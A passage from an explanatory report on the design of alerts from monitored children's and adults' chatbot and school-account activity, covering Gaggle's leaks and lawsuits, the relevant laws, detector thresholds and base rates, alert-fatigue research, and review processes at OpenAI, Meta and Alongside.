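These figures describe what companies advertised more than two years ago. Some companies may employ reviewers without saying so, and one company's website had almost no information. But if the figures are roughly right, many schools receive alerts that nobody has checked. O'Daffer and colleagues also point out that pupils who have only a school device come under the most surveillance, so a child's privacy depends partly on whether the family can afford a second laptop.

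Monitoring creates copies of what people write, and those copies can leak. Reporters from The Seattle Times and the Associated Press asked Vancouver's school district for records about its use of Gaggle, and the district accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents. Gaggle had saved a screenshot of whatever set off each alert, and anyone with the link could open it without a password. Pupils had written about depression, addiction and eating disorders. The files included poems, college essays and extracts from role-play with AI chatbots, many with the pupil's name attached.

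Gaggle has since changed its system so that the links stop working after 72 hours for anyone who isn't logged in. The company says they must stay open until then because emergency contacts often get alerts on their phones late at night and need to respond quickly. That is a real safety reason, but it also means that for three days anyone with a forwarded link can read highly sensitive material about a child.

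The benefit to the district is unclear. Its latest contract with Gaggle cost $328,036 for three school years, about the cost of one extra counselor. In the year to October 2024, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 pupils, about a tenth of the district's enrollment. Staff described children they had helped, but Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that the software measurably reduces suicide or violence. RAND's 2023 report found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks.

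Young adults support schools monitoring pupils' social media less than parents and school staff do. In October 2019, Burke and colleagues surveyed 206 young adults aged 18 to 22, 205 parents, 77 teachers and 41 administrators. On a scale from 1 to 7, young adults' average support was 3.84, close to neutral, while the other groups averaged between 4.76 and 4.92. Young adults also saw more risk and less benefit in the monitoring.

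People who were not heterosexual were also less supportive, at 4.01 against 4.55. But 49 of those 67 people were young adults, compared with about a third of the heterosexual respondents, and the comparison did not adjust for age group. Age alone would account for roughly three quarters of the gap. The survey is therefore weak evidence that sexual minorities object more to monitoring, even though the Vancouver documents show that monitoring can harm them more. It was also about public posts, and people might feel differently about private conversations with a chatbot.

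### The Lawrence lawsuit

Nine current and former students sued the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, in August 2025 over its use of Gaggle, which began in November 2023. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* (2025), they say the district searches every pupil's files without any suspicion of wrongdoing, in breach of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free expression and forbid unreasonable searches. They also allege that the software removed students' photographs and artwork and often intercepted messages asking teachers, counselors or parents for help. School officials judged almost two thirds of the alerts in one ten-month period to be non-issues.

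*Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that administrators agreed to exempt student journalists from the monitoring so that they could protect confidential material, but the students allege that the district never honored the exemption. An amended complaint adds that students cannot opt out of the monitoring, according to The Lawrence Times' *Students allege open records violations in amended lawsuit*.

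In the fall of 2025, the district replaced Gaggle with a similar product called ManagedMethods, without an announcement or a board vote, and then argued that the change should end the case. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs* reports that Judge Kathryn Vratil rejected that argument in April 2026 because the new product has nearly identical capabilities. She removed the school board and two administrators as defendants, and dismissed claims by students who had already graduated because the district no longer monitors them. The constitutional claims against the district continue.

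The plaintiffs' clearest win so far is over public records. Student journalists had asked for contracts and internal messages about the switch, and the district took months to respond. In June 2026 Vratil found that the district had not acted in good faith, and over the summer she ordered it to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees. Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students* (2026) gives 4 January 2027 as the date of the jury trial. No court has yet decided whether the monitoring itself is lawful.

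### Monitoring adults

Adults are already independent, so monitoring one has to be justified by something other than immaturity, such as an employer's property, a court's finding or the adult's own request.

Research offers little evidence that monitoring workers raises their output. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid and colleagues, 2022) pooled 94 samples covering 23,461 workers. The average correlation between monitoring and performance was −0.01, which is effectively zero. The correlation with stress was 0.11, so monitoring accounts for only about 1% of the differences in stress between workers. Another meta-analysis that year, by Siegel, König and Lazar, found the same two correlations and slightly lower job satisfaction with monitoring, but the two analyses probably share many studies. Ravid and colleagues also found that workers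 had better attitudes where monitoring was more open and less invasive, but it raised stress whatever form it took.

Employers have other reasons to look at AI logs, such as finding out whether someone has pasted customers' records into a chatbot. A manager can have software check for customer data without reading what the same employee asked about depression or about how to file a complaint against that manager.

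Three ways of watching over an adult differ mainly in who controls them:

| | ChatGPT's Trusted Contact | Employer's monitoring | Guardian's monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who starts it | the user | the employer | the guardian, under powers from a court |
| Who gets the report | one person the user picks, who must accept | whoever the employer chooses | the guardian |
| What it covers | a serious concern about suicide | whatever the employer collects, within the law | whatever the guardian's powers allow |
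| How the adult can avoid it | by not setting it up | often only by leaving the job | by objecting to the guardian or the court |

Trusted Contact largely solves the problem of the dangerous overseer, because a user can pick a sister instead of a violent husband. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* gives a minimum age of 18, or 19 in Korea. Because the choice is left to the user, the feature doesn't protect people who have nobody to name or who never set it up, and isolated people are likely to be common in both groups. A controlling partner could also insist on being the contact, but would then learn only about a crisis, not everything else the user had typed.

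An employee's consent means less, because employees who refuse may lose their job. A guardian may not need consent to monitor an adult in their care, but the adult may still be able to understand an explanation and object, and deserves the chance to do so. Guardians sometimes exploit the people in their care, so if someone tells a chatbot that money is missing, the guardian who handles their money should not be the only person alerted.

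### Rules now in force

The UK's children's code deals most directly with telling children that they are being monitored. It is a statutory code from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, and has applied in full since September 2021. If an online service lets a parent monitor a child's activity or track the child's location, the company should show the child an obvious sign while this is happening and explain parental controls in terms the child can understand. This duty falls on the company, not the parent. The regulator has been reviewing the code since Parliament changed data protection law in 2025.

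The EU's AI Act sets rules on keeping logs and notifying workers only for systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior. An ordinary chatbot does not become high-risk just because an employee uses it. Organizations that use a high-risk system must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise, and employers must notify affected workers and their representatives before using it. The logs are meant for tracing what the system did, and the duty to keep them does not give a line manager the right to browse them. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027, so an employer should check which date applies. The EU's general data protection law already requires employers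 to tell staff what personal data they collect and why.

In the United States, state chatbot laws mostly regulate how the chatbot treats its user. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and to give similar reminders to all users. Neither law gives parents a right to read conversations or requires companies to alert them, so a company that sends reports to parents in these states has to set most of the limits itself.

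### Choices, and what they cost

Before monitoring starts, the person should receive a notice that says in plain words what the system collects, what triggers a report and who will see it. Secret monitoring would catch more at first. The Vancouver counselor said that students find workarounds once they know they are being flagged, and a teenager can easily switch to another chatbot. But a child who discovers secret monitoring has a good reason to stop telling the parent things, and most of what parents know about their children seems to come from what the children tell them.

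A six-year-old can't meaningfully consent to monitoring, and a pupil whose only computer is a school laptop can't really refuse it. ChatGPT has a workable compromise for teenagers. The teen must accept the link to a parent's account and can break it at any time, but OpenAI tells the parent if they do. A teenager heading into a crisis may well break the link, and the parent will know that something has changed but not what. A teenager with an abusive parent may be safer staying linked and saying nothing, because the message to the parent makes breaking the link dangerous.

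Letting the monitored person see the same report takes little effort and catches mistakes. The pupil who wrote "i wont be here for the exam" could have explained about Ohio in a sentence. Urgent alerts are an exception, because someone about to attempt suicide might act sooner or hide after seeing one, and an abuser who checks a child's phone might read it too. A short delay is reasonable in these cases, provided that a named person decides on it and the monitored person eventually gets the copy.

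Disclosing as little as possible makes false alarms harder for the recipient to recognize. A trained reviewer who sees more can partly make up for this, but then one more stranger reads the conversation.

Someone must be able to open the transcript to resolve doubtful cases. In a school or workplace, that could be one or two trained people who record their reason each time and lose access when the case closes. The monitored person's direct manager should not be one of them. Restricting access causes delays, which matter most at night. Having counselors log in from their phones would be safer than using an open link, but a forgotten password will sometimes delay them by minutes.

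How long to keep a record depends on what it contains. Weekly counts reveal little and can be kept for months. An overseer could delete quoted messages and screenshots, the material that leaked in Vancouver, after perhaps 30 days unless a case is open. The 30-day figure is a judgment, and the law may require keeping some records longer. Early deletion can destroy evidence of abuse that a child only reports a year later. It can also prevent anyone from finding out why an alert was wrong or never came.

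Monitoring should also have an end date, so that it stops unless someone decides to renew it. For an employee, the date might be the end of an investigation, and for an adult with a guardian, the court's next review. ChatGPT's parental controls end when OpenAI identifies the account holder as 18 or older, and OpenAI notifies both the teen and the parent. Safety notifications stop then too, although the risk of suicide doesn't drop at 18. An 18-year-old can instead name a Trusted Contact, who could be the same parent, and the notice that parental controls have ended would be a good place to suggest this.

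The most important choice for the 15-year-old is who else can receive alerts. OpenAI lets a teen link with only one parent or guardian at a time, which helps only children who have a safe parent or guardian. A better system would privately ask every child, at setup and again later, whom to contact in an emergency, and would offer a school counselor or a crisis service as well as relatives. Asking every child would keep the question from revealing which children feel unsafe at home. Because some children will be too frightened to answer honestly, the system should also withhold an alert from a parent whom the child describes as a threat, and send it to the alternative recipient instead.

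This will sometimes go wrong. Teenagers say harsh things about good parents, so a loving father could be the last to hear that his son is suicidal. Someone has to be on call because a counselor may be asleep at 1 a.m., and a crisis worker who has never met the boy knows less about him than his family does. If his life is in immediate danger, whoever can reach him first may have to be told, even if that is his father, but they can be told he needs help now without learning about Sam.

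## Deciding when to send an alert

Before anyone can be alerted about the 15-year-old, software has to pick his message out of everything children typed that night. It will sometimes flag a harmless message and sometimes miss a dangerous one. The people who run the software can choose, within limits, which error happens more often, and their choice affects whether anyone still reads the alerts six months later.

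### How a detector works

A detector, the software that picks out messages, is usually an AI model. It reads a message, often with some of the surrounding conversation, and scores how closely the message resembles examples that people have labeled as dangerous. If the score reaches a threshold the company or school has set, the detector flags the message, and the flag becomes an alert unless a later check stops it.

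Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1. "im going to kill myself tonight" might score 0.95, "i wont be here for the exam" 0.70 and "this essay is killing me" 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the first two messages, and with a threshold of 0.8 it flags only the first. The higher threshold prevents a false alert about the pupil who wrote the second message because they are moving to Ohio, but it also misses a pupil who types the same words and means suicide. No threshold can separate those two pupils, because their messages have the same score. The detector would need more information, such as the line about Ohio.

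Developers often train detectors on collections of messages in which dangerous ones are far more common than in real life, so a score of 0.70 doesn't mean a 70% chance of danger.

### Why most alerts can be false

Take an invented school district with 10,000 pupils, 20 of whom need urgent help in a given month. The base rate is therefore 0.2%. The detector flags 90% of those 20 pupils, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That gives 18 true alerts and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,980), so only 15% of the alerts are true. The general formula is:

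positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-flag rate × (1 − base rate))

Here that is 0.0018 ÷ (0.0018 + 0.00998), or 0.15. The 1% is plausible because it would give about 11% of pupils a false flag in a year, and Gaggle flagged about a tenth of the pupils in Vancouver, Washington, in a year.

This detector classifies 99% of pupils correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would classify 99.8% correctly. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021) reports accuracy above 95% for the most serious self-harm alerts from Bark, a company whose software monitors school accounts. A school can't work out from that figure how many children the software would miss or how many of its alerts would be false.

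Buyers should also ask what a false-flag rate is a percentage of. The 1% in the example is the share of pupils wrongly flagged each month. If each pupil sends 100 messages a month and a detector wrongly flags 1% of messages, about 63% of pupils will get at least one false flag. To keep the figure at 1% of pupils, the detector can wrongly flag only about one message in 10,000.

The base rate matters as much as the quality of the detector. If a counselor used the same detector only on 100 pupils who were already struggling, and 10 of them needed urgent help, it would flag nine of the 10 and about one other pupil. Ninety percent of the alerts would then be true. (Pupils who are struggling probably write more dark things even when they are in no danger, so the real figure would be lower.)

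Moving the threshold changes the numbers for the whole district roughly like this:

| Threshold | Pupils in need flagged | Pupils in need missed | Other pupils flagged | Share of flags that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 19 | 1 | 499 | 4% |
| Middle | 18 | 2 | 100 | 15% |
| High | 12 | 8 | 10 | 55% |

The high threshold looks best in the last column but leaves eight children without help. Moving from high to middle reaches six more of them and adds 90 false alarms, or 15 for each additional child. Moving from middle to low reaches one more child and adds about 400 false alarms. Most people would accept 15 wasted phone calls to reach a suicidal child. Accepting 400 is harder to defend, because staff who must check 500 flags a month will probably check many badly.

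A false alarm can lead to much worse than a phone call, though. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes a 13-year-old in Tennessee who made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a chat with friends on her school account, which Gaggle monitored. Police arrested her before the morning was over, and her mother says they strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as a teachable moment. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations. Some of those may have saved a life, but a lawyer told Lurye that many children remember them as traumatic.

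The right threshold for a detector depends on what the recipient will do about an alert. If the recipient will talk privately with the pupil, the threshold can be low. If the recipient has to call the police, it should be much higher, or a person who can recognize a joke should read the conversation first.

### The same detector in a school and in a family

The invented district gets about 118 unreviewed alerts a month, or five or six every school day. A family with one child who is fine has a 1% chance of a false alert each month, so it would get one about every eight years on average. If false alerts were spread evenly across these families, a little under half would get at least one between the child's thirteenth and eighteenth birthdays. In practice they would cluster among children who write horror stories or complain dramatically, so a few families would get several and most would get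 none.

This detector could easily send the district's counselors more alerts than they can handle, though any one parent would hardly ever get one. Unless someone reviews it, an alert has the same 15% chance of being true whether it goes to a counselor or a parent. A counselor who has seen several hundred learns roughly how often they are true, but a parent getting a first alert has nothing to compare it with and may well assume the worst. So while schools need fewer alerts, families mainly need alerts that are more likely to be true.

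### What happened in Lawrence

The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, started using Gaggle districtwide to monitor students' computer use on 20 November 2023. In the first few weeks, Gaggle detected 408 items of concern and issued alerts for 188 of them, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*.

Gaggle sorts what it finds into three levels. It records minor violations such as swearing but sends no alert about them. It sends building administrators a non-urgent alert about "questionable content", and it calls, texts and emails them immediately about possible suicide, violence, drug abuse or harassment. Nine of the 188 alerts were at the highest level, and nearly all the rest were for questionable content.

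The non-urgent alerts hurt staff's goodwill the most. They arrived at all hours, even on weekends, and went to people who had expected to get alerts only rarely. The district had held a day of training a week before the launch but left out its mental health staff, some of whom began getting notifications without knowing what they were. The superintendent apologized and said that some notifications could wait until the next workday. Delaying those notifications from the start would have fixed much of the problem without changing the detector.

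A high school locked down briefly on 1 December after Gaggle sent an alert about threatening language in a pupil's email account. Officials decided nobody had made a threat, and the district said the system had worked as intended. The superintendent believed some alerts had saved pupils' lives.

Gaggle was still far more selective than the district's older keyword filter, which kept running alongside it. The filter produced 546,572 detections over the same period, more than anyone could have read. A district spokesperson said a large majority were false because the filter can't take context into account.

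Gaggle sent more than 1,200 alerts over ten months, or about four a day, and school officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, according to Lurye. Homework caused more than 200 of the false alarms, at least a quarter of the total. Gaggle flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". It also wrongly flagged a photography class's pictures as nudity and deleted them from the students' accounts, and staff called the students to the principal's office. Students who had kept copies could show that the flag was wrong. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alarms.

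If a little over a third of Gaggle's alerts in Lawrence concerned something real, it did better there than the unreviewed detector did in the hypothetical district. The comparison is loose because a real issue isn't necessarily an emergency. Still, finding real issues that often gives staff a reason to keep reading the alerts.

No one can tell from these figures how many pupils Gaggle missed, because they count only cases where it sent an alert. Suppose 400 of the 1,200 alerts were about real problems. Gaggle would have caught about 91% of the pupils with such problems if there were 440 of them, but only 10% if there were 4,000. The district would have recorded the same figures either way. The settings it changed to reduce false alarms may also have caused more misses, and its alert figures would have shown only the drop in false alarms. To find misses, someone has to check cases where no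 alert went out, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did when it tested ChatGPT's notifications. Lurye adds that monitoring companies don't disclose their false-alarm rates, so a school that doesn't do its own counting won't know those either.

### What doctors do with too many alerts

The best evidence on alert fatigue comes from medicine. When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software may warn that it interacts badly with another. The doctor can change the prescription or override the warning.

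Doctors override most drug-interaction warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated an override rate of 79.8%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found a rate of 90%, even though some of the systems had already cut their alerts substantially.

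A doctor who overrides a bad warning is doing the right thing, so these rates don't prove fatigue, though they are often quoted as proof. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies, in which reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of overrides to be appropriate, depending on the study and the type of alert. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large hospital where prescribers overrode 88% of 38,409 warnings that the software classed as very severe. Pharmacists had a recommendation to make in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. One combination of two blood thinners caused half of all the warnings. Homework similarly caused many of the alerts in Lawrence, and changing one rule in either place could spare staff a large share of the useless alerts.

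*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one defined a measure of alert fatigue. It suggests looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses, compared with the same people's earlier responses. A school could do this by recording how quickly staff act on alerts that turn out to be real and checking whether they slow down over the year.

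*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) comes closest to showing what causes alert fatigue. It covers three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. A typical clinician got more than 4,000 reminders a year, such as a prompt to offer a flu vaccine, and about 1,000 drug warnings. Clinicians accepted about a fifth of the reminders and under 1% of the drug warnings.

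The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to how many reminders they accepted, but for each additional reminder per visit, they were 30% less likely to accept any given one. If that compounds, three more per visit would cut acceptance by about two thirds. About a quarter of reminders were repeats for the same patient within a year, and acceptance fell by 10% for every five percentage points that this share rose. Clinicians who had dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed its repeats 88% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it.

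Ancker and colleagues also tested whether people get used to an alert. They followed six new reminders, and responses peaked early and then declined for only one. That reminder was for flu vaccines, and the decline probably reflected the end of the flu season. But six is a small number, and they cite an earlier study in which responses to an alert about clinical trials fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

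The study compared clinicians with one another, so it can't prove that extra reminders caused the lower acceptance. Clinicians who got more reminders may have had sicker patients and less time for a flu vaccine. Many of the repeated reminders may also have been about advice the clinician had already rejected for a good reason. An experiment would be more convincing, and Ancker and colleagues cite one. In *Public health communications and alert fatigue*, Baseman, Revere and colleagues (2013) studied health workers who received public health messages in a randomized trial. They found that each additional message per week cut the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. If half the workers would otherwise have remembered a message, one more message per week would reduce that to about 37%.

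Sorting alerts by severity seems to help. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital where the software's mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they concerned, its warnings 54% and its reminders 1%. If doctors can't easily dismiss a mandatory alert, that probably explains part of the gap. But reminders made up 42% of all the alerts despite having almost no effect. A system could put such reminders in a weekly list instead.

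Alert fatigue can also be dangerous. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from devices that patients wear, and 30 of them found mostly negative effects. Some staff ignored alarms that could have signaled that a patient was getting worse, and others switched them off.

### What carries over to parents

None of these studies involved parents. School counselors are fairly similar to the doctors, since they also get many alerts, often about the same few people, in the middle of other work. The number of alerts should matter much less for a parent who gets one in eight years.

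A teenager who is writing a novel about a suicide might set off an alert with every chapter, and after the third her parents may stop opening them. A system can avoid this by treating alerts about the same child and subject as one open case and adding new messages to it. But a second mention of suicide could mean that the child is getting worse, so the system should send a new alert if she says something new or more serious, though not if she only edits an existing chapter.

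The timing of alerts probably matters for parents and managers too. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* tended to quickly dismiss alerts that appeared at the wrong point in their work, such as when they had opened a patient's chart for another reason. Similarly, a parent who gets a non-urgent alert during a meeting may swipe it away and forget it. One clinician in the study felt no fatigue because the alerts were so poor that staff didn't rely on them. A parent who never complains about alerts may not be relying on them either.

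False alarms are also worse for parents than for doctors. A doctor can check the patient's chart, see that the warning doesn't apply and dismiss it in seconds without the patient knowing. A parent usually isn't trained to judge suicide risk and often can check only by asking the child, who then learns that something private set off an alarm. A few false alarms could do more harm to the parent's relationship with the child than hundreds do in a clinic.

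Parents may get more alerts in future. Each company sets its threshold as if its alerts were the only ones. A family with a teenager on Instagram, ChatGPT and a monitored school laptop could already get alerts from three sources. If each source sends one false alarm every eight years, the family gets one false alarm about every two years and eight months.

### Checking an alert before sending it

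Having someone check each flag before an alert goes out can reduce false alarms. If the invented district added a reviewer who kept 95% of the true alerts and dropped 80% of the false ones, its monthly alerts would fall from 118 to 37. About 17 of those would be true and 20 false, so the share of true alerts would rise from 15% to 46%. A family would get a false alert about once every 42 years.

The reviewer also wrongly dismisses alerts about roughly one child in need each month, or nine or ten over a ten-month school year. That is a serious harm, and whether the reviewer is still worth using depends on what staff would do with 118 unreviewed alerts. If the workload would lead them to overlook more than one true alert in twenty, the district reaches more children with the reviewer. Given how clinicians respond to extra reminders, that seems likely in a busy school. It is less likely in a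 family, where the reason for review is to spare parents and children a false alarm.

Companies organize this check in different ways:

| System | Who checks a flag | Stated time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaggle | the company's moderators | immediate call, text and email for the most urgent level |
| ChatGPT's notifications to parents | trained reviewers | no stated target |
| ChatGPT's Trusted Contact | trained reviewers, after ChatGPT has warned the user | under one hour, as a goal |
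| Alongside | the pupil, then a clinician if the pupil says no | immediate if the pupil says yes; up to 24 hours if not |
| Meta AI's alerts to parents | manual review of every flagged chat | no stated target |

Fewer than half of school monitoring companies advertise that they have moderators to review alerts. Gaggle does have them, but the Lawrence school district still got more than 200 false alarms from homework. A company's moderator can't know that a whole class is writing about *Romeo and Juliet*, as a teacher would. But a pupil may mind a teacher reading a private message far more than a stranger reading it, because the pupil has to face the teacher the next morning. A school could get most of the benefit of teacher review by telling the moderators what its classes are reading and writing about.

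OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says the company would rather alert a parent when there is no real danger than stay silent. Parents can get the notification by text message, email or an alert on their phone. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also notified parents when it bans a linked teenager's ChatGPT account over conversations about acts of violence. An update to the announcement's Swedish edition, *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), says these notices aren't meant to cover fiction, gaming, politics, general anger or abstract questions. A ban is a stricter condition than a high score, since someone must first decide that the user broke the rules. Parents should therefore get fewer false alarms about violence, but they won't be told about worrying conversations that don't lead to a ban.

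For Trusted Contact, OpenAI aims to finish its review in under an hour. ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with the contact, which gives the user a chance to break the news personally. The one-hour goal is for this adult feature and may not apply to the notifications parents receive about their children.

An hour's wait is a long time if someone is about to attempt suicide. In many other cases it makes little difference, because the parent is asleep or at work. A company could shorten the wait in urgent cases by moving explicit statements of immediate intent to the front of the queue.

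The size of the review team also limits how low the threshold can go. Suppose a company has 10 million teenage users and its detector performs like the one in the invented district. The detector would flag about 3,900 of them a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 40 people working eight-hour shifts every day. OpenAI describes its team as small. A small team can keep up if OpenAI's detector makes far fewer false flags than this one, or if OpenAI has set the threshold high and accepts more misses, but outsiders can't tell which is the case.

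**Alongside** is an app that schools give to pupils, with a chatbot that teaches ways of coping with stress, friendships and schoolwork. According to *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* (Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues, 2025), software screens everything pupils type for signs of self-harm, suicidal or homicidal thoughts, abuse and harassment. When it finds one, the chatbot tells the pupil that it is concerned about a risk of serious harm and asks whether it has understood correctly.

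If the pupil says yes, the chatbot asks whether they are thinking of hurting themselves or someone else, are afraid that someone will hurt them, or are worried about another person. It then gives the pupil a questionnaire to measure how serious the risk is, directs them to a crisis line and helps them write a safety plan. At the same time, the system emails and texts school staff. If the pupil says no, a member of Alongside's clinical team reads the chat within 24 hours to check that it was a false alarm.

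The pupil who was moving to Ohio could have cleared up the misunderstanding by tapping "no", but a frightened pupil can also tap "no". Alongside tells pupils that their chats stay confidential unless they report a risk of harm or abuse, so many will guess that "yes" brings in an adult. Suppose that in the invented district half of the 18 pupils in need say yes and 95% of the 100 others say no. School staff would immediately get 14 alerts, nine of them true. The other nine pupils in need would be among the 104 who said no, waiting up to a day for a clinician. Asking the pupil makes the urgent alerts much more reliable, but clinicians then have to catch the children who are least willing to be helped, and 24 hours is too slow for some of them. Cohen and colleagues measured changes in pupils' distress, and their results don't show how often pupils in danger said no.

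In July 2026 Meta began alerting parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account if the teenager's chats with Meta AI suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm. The alerts began in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and are due to reach the rest of the world by the end of the year (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents*, 2026). According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), a dedicated AI system looks for clear references to self-harm, including subtle ones, and people review every chat it flags. If the teenager's meaning is still ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent.

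That instruction makes reviewers less effective at removing false alerts. If reviewers in the invented district followed it, they might keep 99% of the true alerts but drop only half of the false ones. About 18 true alerts and 50 false ones would remain, so 26% would be true instead of 46%. Compared with the stricter reviewer, they would send about 40 more false alerts for each additional child they reached. For suicide that may well be the right choice, provided parents know the alert could be mistaken. Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services about people of any age who seem to be at imminent risk. Doubtful cases should be weighed differently there, because a mistaken alert may embarrass a parent, but a police visit could frighten the whole family.

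Google appears to be preparing similar alerts for its chatbot, Gemini. Schenck (2026), in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, found unreleased text in the Google app in November that would tell children Gemini will notify a parent about chats related to hurting themselves. Google may change or drop the feature before launch. Schenck wonders whether the notice would stop teenagers from raising the subject. If it did, even a good detector would miss more children in danger. For example, if three in ten children in need stopped typing about suicide, a detector that caught 90% of the rest would reach only 63% of those in need. Telling children is still right, for the reasons that apply to any monitoring, but Google could soften the notice's effect by explaining what the parent would and wouldn't see.

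Human review means that strangers read private conversations. For every pupil who needs help, the reviewer in the invented district also reads the messages of five or six who are fine. For most of those who are fine, this is probably less harmful than a false alert to a parent or principal, because the reviewer doesn't know them and can drop the matter. A reviewer can also see that the 15-year-old is afraid of his father, which a detector that only measures suicide risk would miss.

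### One message or a pattern

All of these systems can send an alert about a single conversation, but a system can also wait for several weaker signs. Instagram does this for searches. According to Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026), Instagram alerts a parent when a teenager tries to search for suicide or self-harm terms a few times within a short period. One search is weak evidence, since the teenager might be doing homework or worrying about a friend. Meta chose the threshold partly because too many notifications would make all of them less useful.

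The Bark study by Sumner and colleagues offers the best support for looking at patterns. Researchers from Bark and the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention identified 227 young people whose school accounts had set off a severe alert, which flags a statement about a recent or imminent suicide attempt or self-harm. They matched each young person with five others from the same school who had a similar amount of online activity. Then they looked at earlier alerts of eight less serious types: cyberbullying, violence, drugs, sexual content, hate speech, profanity, depression and milder self-harm content.

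| Types of earlier alert | Odds of a severe alert, compared with none |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 times |
| 2 | 6 times |
| 3 | 15 times |
| 4 | 34 times |
| 5 or more | 79 times |

The figure of 79 is imprecise, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 34 to 180. More seriously, Bark's software produced both the early signs and the outcome. If it tends to flag a particular child's way of writing too readily, that child will collect alerts of every kind. Trained reviewers reduced this problem by confirming the severe alerts. But Sumner and colleagues had no hospital records, so the study shows that minor alerts predict severe ones and only suggests that they predict suicide attempts.

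Even if the figure is exactly right, a pattern alone is a poor reason for an urgent alert. Suppose that one in 2,000 pupils with no earlier alerts needs urgent help in a given month. Multiplying the odds by 79 raises the risk to about one in 26. If every pupil with five types of warning sign triggered an urgent alert, 96% of those alerts would be false. Waiting for a pattern would also miss children who attempt suicide on impulse, with few or no signs beforehand.

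A pattern of earlier alerts is more useful for interpreting an ambiguous message. In the invented district, a pupil in need is 90 times as likely to be flagged as one who isn't (90% against 1%), so a flag multiplies the odds of real need by 90. This raises the chance of real need to about 4% for a pupil with no earlier alerts and to about 78% for a pupil with five types of earlier alert. The 78% figure is too high, because the earlier alerts and the new flag partly reflect the same writing habits and the same software. The difference between the two pupils is still large enough for a reviewer to lean towards treating an ambiguous message from the second as a sign of real need.

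To use patterns this way, the system has to keep counts for every pupil for months, including counts of swearing and sexual content. Even without the messages, these counts would make an unpleasant file on a child. A school could reasonably limit the counts to depression and self-harm, but this would lose some predictive power.

An explicit statement of intent should go to a reviewer immediately, whatever the pupil's history. An ambiguous message should go to a reviewer who can see any earlier ones. A growing pattern without either kind of message can wait until the counselor's next working day, when the counselor can ask how the pupil is doing.

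## Writing the alert and planning the response

A mother who gets an alert at 10:15 p.m. may have only the message to guide her, so what she does next depends heavily on how it is written. During the school day, a counselor can go and find the pupil, but the outcome also depends on whether staff have already agreed who does what.

### The parts of a warning

Researchers have studied for decades how people respond to warnings of floods, fires and chemical leaks. The sociologists Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen reviewed that work in 1990 and concluded that a warning should give its source, the threat, the place, the time and what people should do. These parts carry over fairly well to a message about a chat:

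| Part | In a flood warning | In an alert about a chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | the weather service | the company or school, and whether a person read the conversation |
| Threat | the river will flood | what the child may do, or what someone may do to the child |
| Place | streets near the river | which child, and on which app |
| Time | before 6 p.m. | when the child wrote the message |
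| What to do | move to higher ground | a first step, and whom to call |

The source of an alert matters because a text message that says a child is in danger and asks the parent to tap a link looks like a scam. A company can make parents less likely to doubt a real alert by showing them a sample when they set up the account.

People who get a public warning usually look for confirmation before they act, for example by calling a neighbor. A parent will want confirmation too, and may grab the child's phone to get it. An alert can prevent this by including how sure the sender is and a gentler way to check. It should also include what the chatbot replied, since the child may already have had good or bad advice.

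### Rewriting a vague notice

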